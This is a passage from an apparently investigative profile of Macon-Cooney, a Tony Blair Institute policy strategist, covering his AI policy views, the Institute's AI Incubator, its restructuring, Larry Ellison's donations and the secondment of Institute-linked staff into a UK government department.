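The OpenUK article is milder than the June 2023 AI report he co-wrote. He mentions misuse and concentration of power, but not loss of control or the possible bans on dangerous capabilities that he and his co-authors had raised. Neither topic was likely to come up in an article about open source, so the omission is only weak evidence that he disagreed with the report. In City AM the following April, he praised both Sunak's "pro-innovation stance" and the AI Safety Institute.

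Other people wrote most of the accounts of his spoken remarks, so these need more care. Air Street Press published Nathan Benaich's notes on the London Tech Week panel of June 2023, but they cover only what Benaich himself had prepared. The description of Macon-Cooney as an advocate of "agile regulatory frameworks" in the Air Street Press speaker profile is the organiser's wording.

Air Street Press' *AI, power, and politics* (2025) quotes him from a panel at the Research and Applied AI Summit on 13 June 2025. He said Brussels had "long been the regulator of first resort and the innovator of last", a sharper version of a line in his OpenUK article. He also called governments "incredibly bad at any form of exponential growth". On national control of AI, he said, "You don't need to own the entire stack", meaning the whole chain of technology from chips to applications. He thought a country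 should work out where its strategic advantages lay. The organiser also paraphrases a comparison with countries that buy aircraft from Boeing or Airbus for their national airlines.

The remark about the stack shows that by 2025 he was content for countries to own selected parts of the technology. This is the clearest change in his position since the February 2023 plan for sovereign AI, which he had worked on.

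His view of government has hardly changed since 2019. The listing for *Reimagining the State in the Age of AI*, an interview released by April 2026 on the podcast Searching for Mana, opens with a quotation that is presumably his: "No government in the world is anywhere near AI-native." The quoted remarks from 2025 and 2026 don't address loss of control, so it is unclear whether he still supports the bans that he and his co-authors asked governments to consider in 2023.

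## His present role and the Institute around him

The latest official evidence that Macon-Cooney worked at the Tony Blair Institute is from February 2026, when its *Experts* page listed him in the Policy & Politics team. That list gave no job titles. The latest source for his title is his speaker biography on edie, which was online in December 2025 and called him chief policy strategist. A podcast also published an interview with him by April 2026, but podcasters often record weeks ahead. No later source establishes whether he still held the job, or worked at the Institute at all, in December 2026.

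### Two people responsible for policy

edie's biography puts six fields under him: economic and fiscal policy, health, climate and energy, science and technology, government innovation, and geopolitics. This is a very wide remit, and the description may be out of date. The text refers to "Her Majesty's Treasury", which became His Majesty's in September 2022, but it also mentions the New National Purpose reports, which began in 2023. Somebody had evidently added to an old biography instead of writing a new one, so the six fields could describe his duties in 2023 as easily as in late 2025.

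A second person at the Institute now has policy in his job description. The Institute's staff profile *Patrick Loughran*, online in August 2026, lists Loughran as chief global affairs officer, responsible for policy, communications and politics. He helped found the Institute and returned in 2025 from Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives. Before that he had been the Labour Party's director of policy and a special adviser in Downing Street. His background is mostly in political strategy and communications, while Macon-Cooney's is in economics and technology.

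Neither man's profile mentions the other, and there is no published account of who reports to whom. Loughran is probably the more senior, because his remit covers both policy and politics, matching the Policy & Politics team's name, and a "chief officer" is usually among an organisation's top executives. Macon-Cooney could then have continued to run the policy papers under him. It is also possible that Loughran took over part of Macon-Cooney's job as Macon-Cooney moved towards building AI products.

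### The AI Incubator

That work is on record only in the press. In early 2026 the newsletter Democracy for Sale published *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, an investigation by Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva. It reports that Macon-Cooney and Laura Gilbert, who had run a similarly named unit in government, head an "AI Incubator" inside the Institute. The Institute declined to comment when the reporters put the claim to it before publication. The investigation is the only source for his role in the incubator, but the claim is plausible, since Gilbert was in the same team as him on the February list.

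The Incubator started in spring 2025. Its staff build on existing language models rather than training their own, and the Institute hopes to sell the results to governments, especially in the Gulf. One unfinished product is a "delivery dashboard" that would use AI to advise leaders on decisions. Another is a "policy black box". A former employee said a government would put in all its policies and the software would "come up with something". The best-paid staff reportedly earn up to £370,000.

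This fits what Macon-Cooney said in June 2025 about not needing to own the whole chain of technology, because the Institute would rent the models and own only the applications. But it is harder to reconcile with the Institute's role as an adviser, because he had spent years arguing that governments should buy more from new technology companies, and an organisation with its own AI tools to sell has a direct interest in that advice.

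Several insiders thought the plan was hopeless. One asked what would stop OpenAI from doing the same thing, and another said the products existed only "on PowerPoint slides". Many of the critics had left, some perhaps in the redundancies that helped pay for the change, so they may have been harsher than colleagues who stayed. But their commercial doubt is reasonable, because the Institute's advantage is that it knows how governments work, and a large AI company could hire people who know that too.

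Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who has criticised the Institute's proposals on AI and copyright, objected on different grounds. She said that political decisions made by "black-box technologies" were incompatible with trust and democracy, because voters expect politicians to think policies through and answer for them. Her objection applies much more strongly to software that recommends a policy than to a dashboard that shows a minister which hospital projects are late.

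### The reorganisation and the planned AI centre

The Institute laid off dozens of staff in late 2025. A former employee told Geoghegan and his colleagues that the move from consultancy to providing technology was the "main reason".

In January 2026 the Tony Blair Institute (2026) announced that Andreea Zugravu, a former partner at the consultancy McKinsey, would run its European work. By May the Institute was preparing to restructure its Brussels office, which it had opened three years earlier, according to Politico's *Tony Blair's consultancy doubles down on AI and restructures in Europe* (2026). Responding to a report that it would cut staff as it turned towards AI, the Institute told Politico that it was carrying out an "organisational review" and would keep a presence in Brussels to support Zugravu. It did not deny that there would be cuts.

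Politico also reported that the Institute would open a centre for "leading in the age of AI" in the autumn of 2026, as part of an effort to become governments' main partner on the technology. The article does not name Macon-Cooney, say who would run the centre, or explain whether it would absorb the Incubator, work beside it or just be a new name for it. His experience would make him an obvious candidate for a senior role there, but there is no evidence that he has one. It is also unclear whether the centre opened on time.

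That autumn, Blair was still making the case for AI, warning that politicians who failed to adapt to it would suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage" (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*). He also wanted governments to use AI to help with policy decisions, which is what the Incubator's products are meant to do.

### Income and Larry Ellison's donations

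The Institute's turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million, according to *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, a New Statesman investigation (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025). The article contrasts it with Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, well-known British think tanks with incomes of £4.3 million in 2023–24. The comparison is a little unfair, because those organisations mostly publish research, while the Tony Blair Institute also advises governments abroad and is closer to a consultancy in size and business.

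InfluenceWatch, a conservative American watchdog, puts the Institute's 2024 revenue at $161.3 million and its expenses at $163.0 million in its profile *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a shortfall of $1.7 million. Geoghegan and his colleagues report a larger loss of $4.3 million for that year. Tax or currency losses might account for the difference. Either loss was small relative to the Institute's income.

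Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, is the Institute's best-known donor. His foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative outlet, divides this into $130 million for 2021 to 2023 and another $218 million in later pledges. The first sum averages about $43 million a year, or roughly 30 per cent of the Institute's 2023 turnover. The Institute has insisted that Ellison is one of many major funders. These figures are compatible with that, but the Institute would still struggle to replace him.

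He planned to fund the Incubator but decided not to, according to Geoghegan and his colleagues' sources, so the Institute took the money from other parts of the organisation. Going ahead without its largest known donor is modest evidence of the Institute's independence, but the episode also shows how much the rest of the staff could lose when one man changes his mind.

Companies also pay the Institute. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"*, revealed a membership scheme that starts at $25,000 a year and offers "networking" at party conferences. Days later Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony's minor tantrum*, quoted a source who said that at least one company had paid £500,000. Internal documents list Visa, Coinbase and the software company ServiceNow among the top-tier members. The Institute denies any impropriety and has accused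 Geoghegan of "a partisan anti-TBI agenda". Many organisations sell access to conference events, so the criticism depends on whether members also got a say in policy, which is a fair question because the Institute offers "a stronger voice" in policy debates.

### Does the money shape the policy?

The New Statesman investigation drew on interviews with 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymous. Some said Ellison's money had created a culture of AI boosterism that amounted to lobbying for Oracle. Two recalled sections about risk beginning to disappear from their draft report. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a former data analyst who spoke on the record, said senior colleagues had dismissed his warnings about unreliable power and weak cybersecurity in African countries.

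The Institute's financial documents also show that it offered technology-related support to one in five of its client countries in 2020 and to more than four in five in 2022. Ellison's large donations began between those years, but so did the Covid vaccination campaigns, for which many governments wanted digital records. The timing alone doesn't show how much either contributed to the increase.

The critics have a more specific example in health records. In an August 2024 paper, the Institute found "good reasons" to build the NHS's new digital records with an existing system run by Oracle, and called one run by Oracle's rival Palantir "a controversial option". Both judgements may be correct, since privacy groups had opposed Palantir's work for the NHS. But readers cannot know whether the Institute would have written the same without Ellison's donations.

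Former staff also worried that poorer countries would become dependent on Oracle systems that were free at first and expensive later. Rwanda, where the Institute has worked for more than 15 years, issued a tender in 2021 to replace its Oracle databases because they cost so much to license and support. This supports the staff's worry about price, but it also shows that a government close to the Institute felt free to look for another supplier.

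The Institute replied that it and Oracle "are two separate entities", that it does not advocate for any technology company's commercial interests, and that governments alone choose their suppliers. That last point is true but doesn't answer the charge, because an adviser can still influence which supplier a government chooses.

Geoghegan and Bulman name Macon-Cooney twice. They repeat his assurance about ringfenced donations, and they report that he sometimes attended the joint retreats with Oracle executives that were being held by 2023 at the Institute's London headquarters. Awo Ablo, who came to sit on both organisations' boards, sometimes attended too. The reporters call Macon-Cooney "Blair's key adviser", a stronger description than the one in his own biographical notes. They do not accuse him of changing a paper to suit Oracle, and they say there is no suggestion of illegality.

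His career is a partial defence against the broad version of the charge. He was already calling for a state rebuilt around technology in December 2019, more than a year before the period covered by the reported donations. Geoghegan and Bulman point out that Ellison called NHS data "fragmented" when Blair interviewed him by video at a Dubai summit in February 2025, two weeks before the Institute used the same word about Britain's data infrastructure. But the idea of a central platform for NHS data did not start with that interview, because Macon-Cooney had proposed one in March 2024. Ellison had been a donor for about three years by then, however, and his money may have affected how much the Institute published on the subject and which risks it left out.

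### Staff inside the technology department

In March 2026, Shone investigated staff placements in an article for openDemocracy (2026). One concerned Gilbert, a civil servant whom the Tony Blair Institute had reportedly hired and sent back to her old job. Shone described the arrangement as a possible way around rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. Gilbert said that she was on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a separate research organisation that Ellison funds, and was handing over her team to an interim replacement. Her OpenUK profile also lists the Ellison Institute as her main employer at the time. She therefore appears to be right about who employed her, but the secondment still put an employee of an Ellison-funded body inside the department.

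The other case involved Tom Westgarth, who had written the 2023 AI report with Macon-Cooney. The Institute paid his salary while he spent 11 months in the department from November 2024. Shone first describes Westgarth as claiming a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but the LinkedIn text Shone quotes says that Westgarth advised "on delivering" it. The government published the plan in January 2025, so most of Westgarth's secondment came after it was drafted. The Institute said the secondment was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it.

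Faculty, the Institute's partner on its 2024 paper, also lent the department a mid-level employee for four months from October 2024. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, but from the education and housing ministries, not the department that hosted its employee.

Macon-Cooney is not one of the secondees, and none of Shone's findings ties him to the decisions to send them. The government said it made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and that its usual propriety rules applied. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, replied that Britain should build its own open-source systems without help from the two institutes' staff.

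The documents that Geoghegan and Bulman obtained are better evidence of influence than the secondments. In May 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told officials to work with the Institute on the National Data Library, a planned system for linking government data, and attached the Institute's "initial scoping work". Charlotte Refsum, the Institute's health policy director, joined a government working group on data and technology for the NHS ten-year plan. The finished plan included the Institute's two main proposals on health data: a single route for access and a host outside the NHS. Refsum was in the same team as Macon-Cooney in February 2026, and his biography includes health in his remit, but neither fact shows what he did on the plan.

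People have also moved from government to the Institute. Liam Wilkinson, the technology department's head of AI incubation, left on 31 March 2026 and became a principal applied AI engineer at the Institute two weeks later (DSIT, 2026). The department barred him from lobbying the government for a year but let him deal with the government on Institute work "aligned with government policy". That exception is generous, because the government has often adopted the Institute's policies.

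In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, merged the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with the business department and returned responsibility for digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026).
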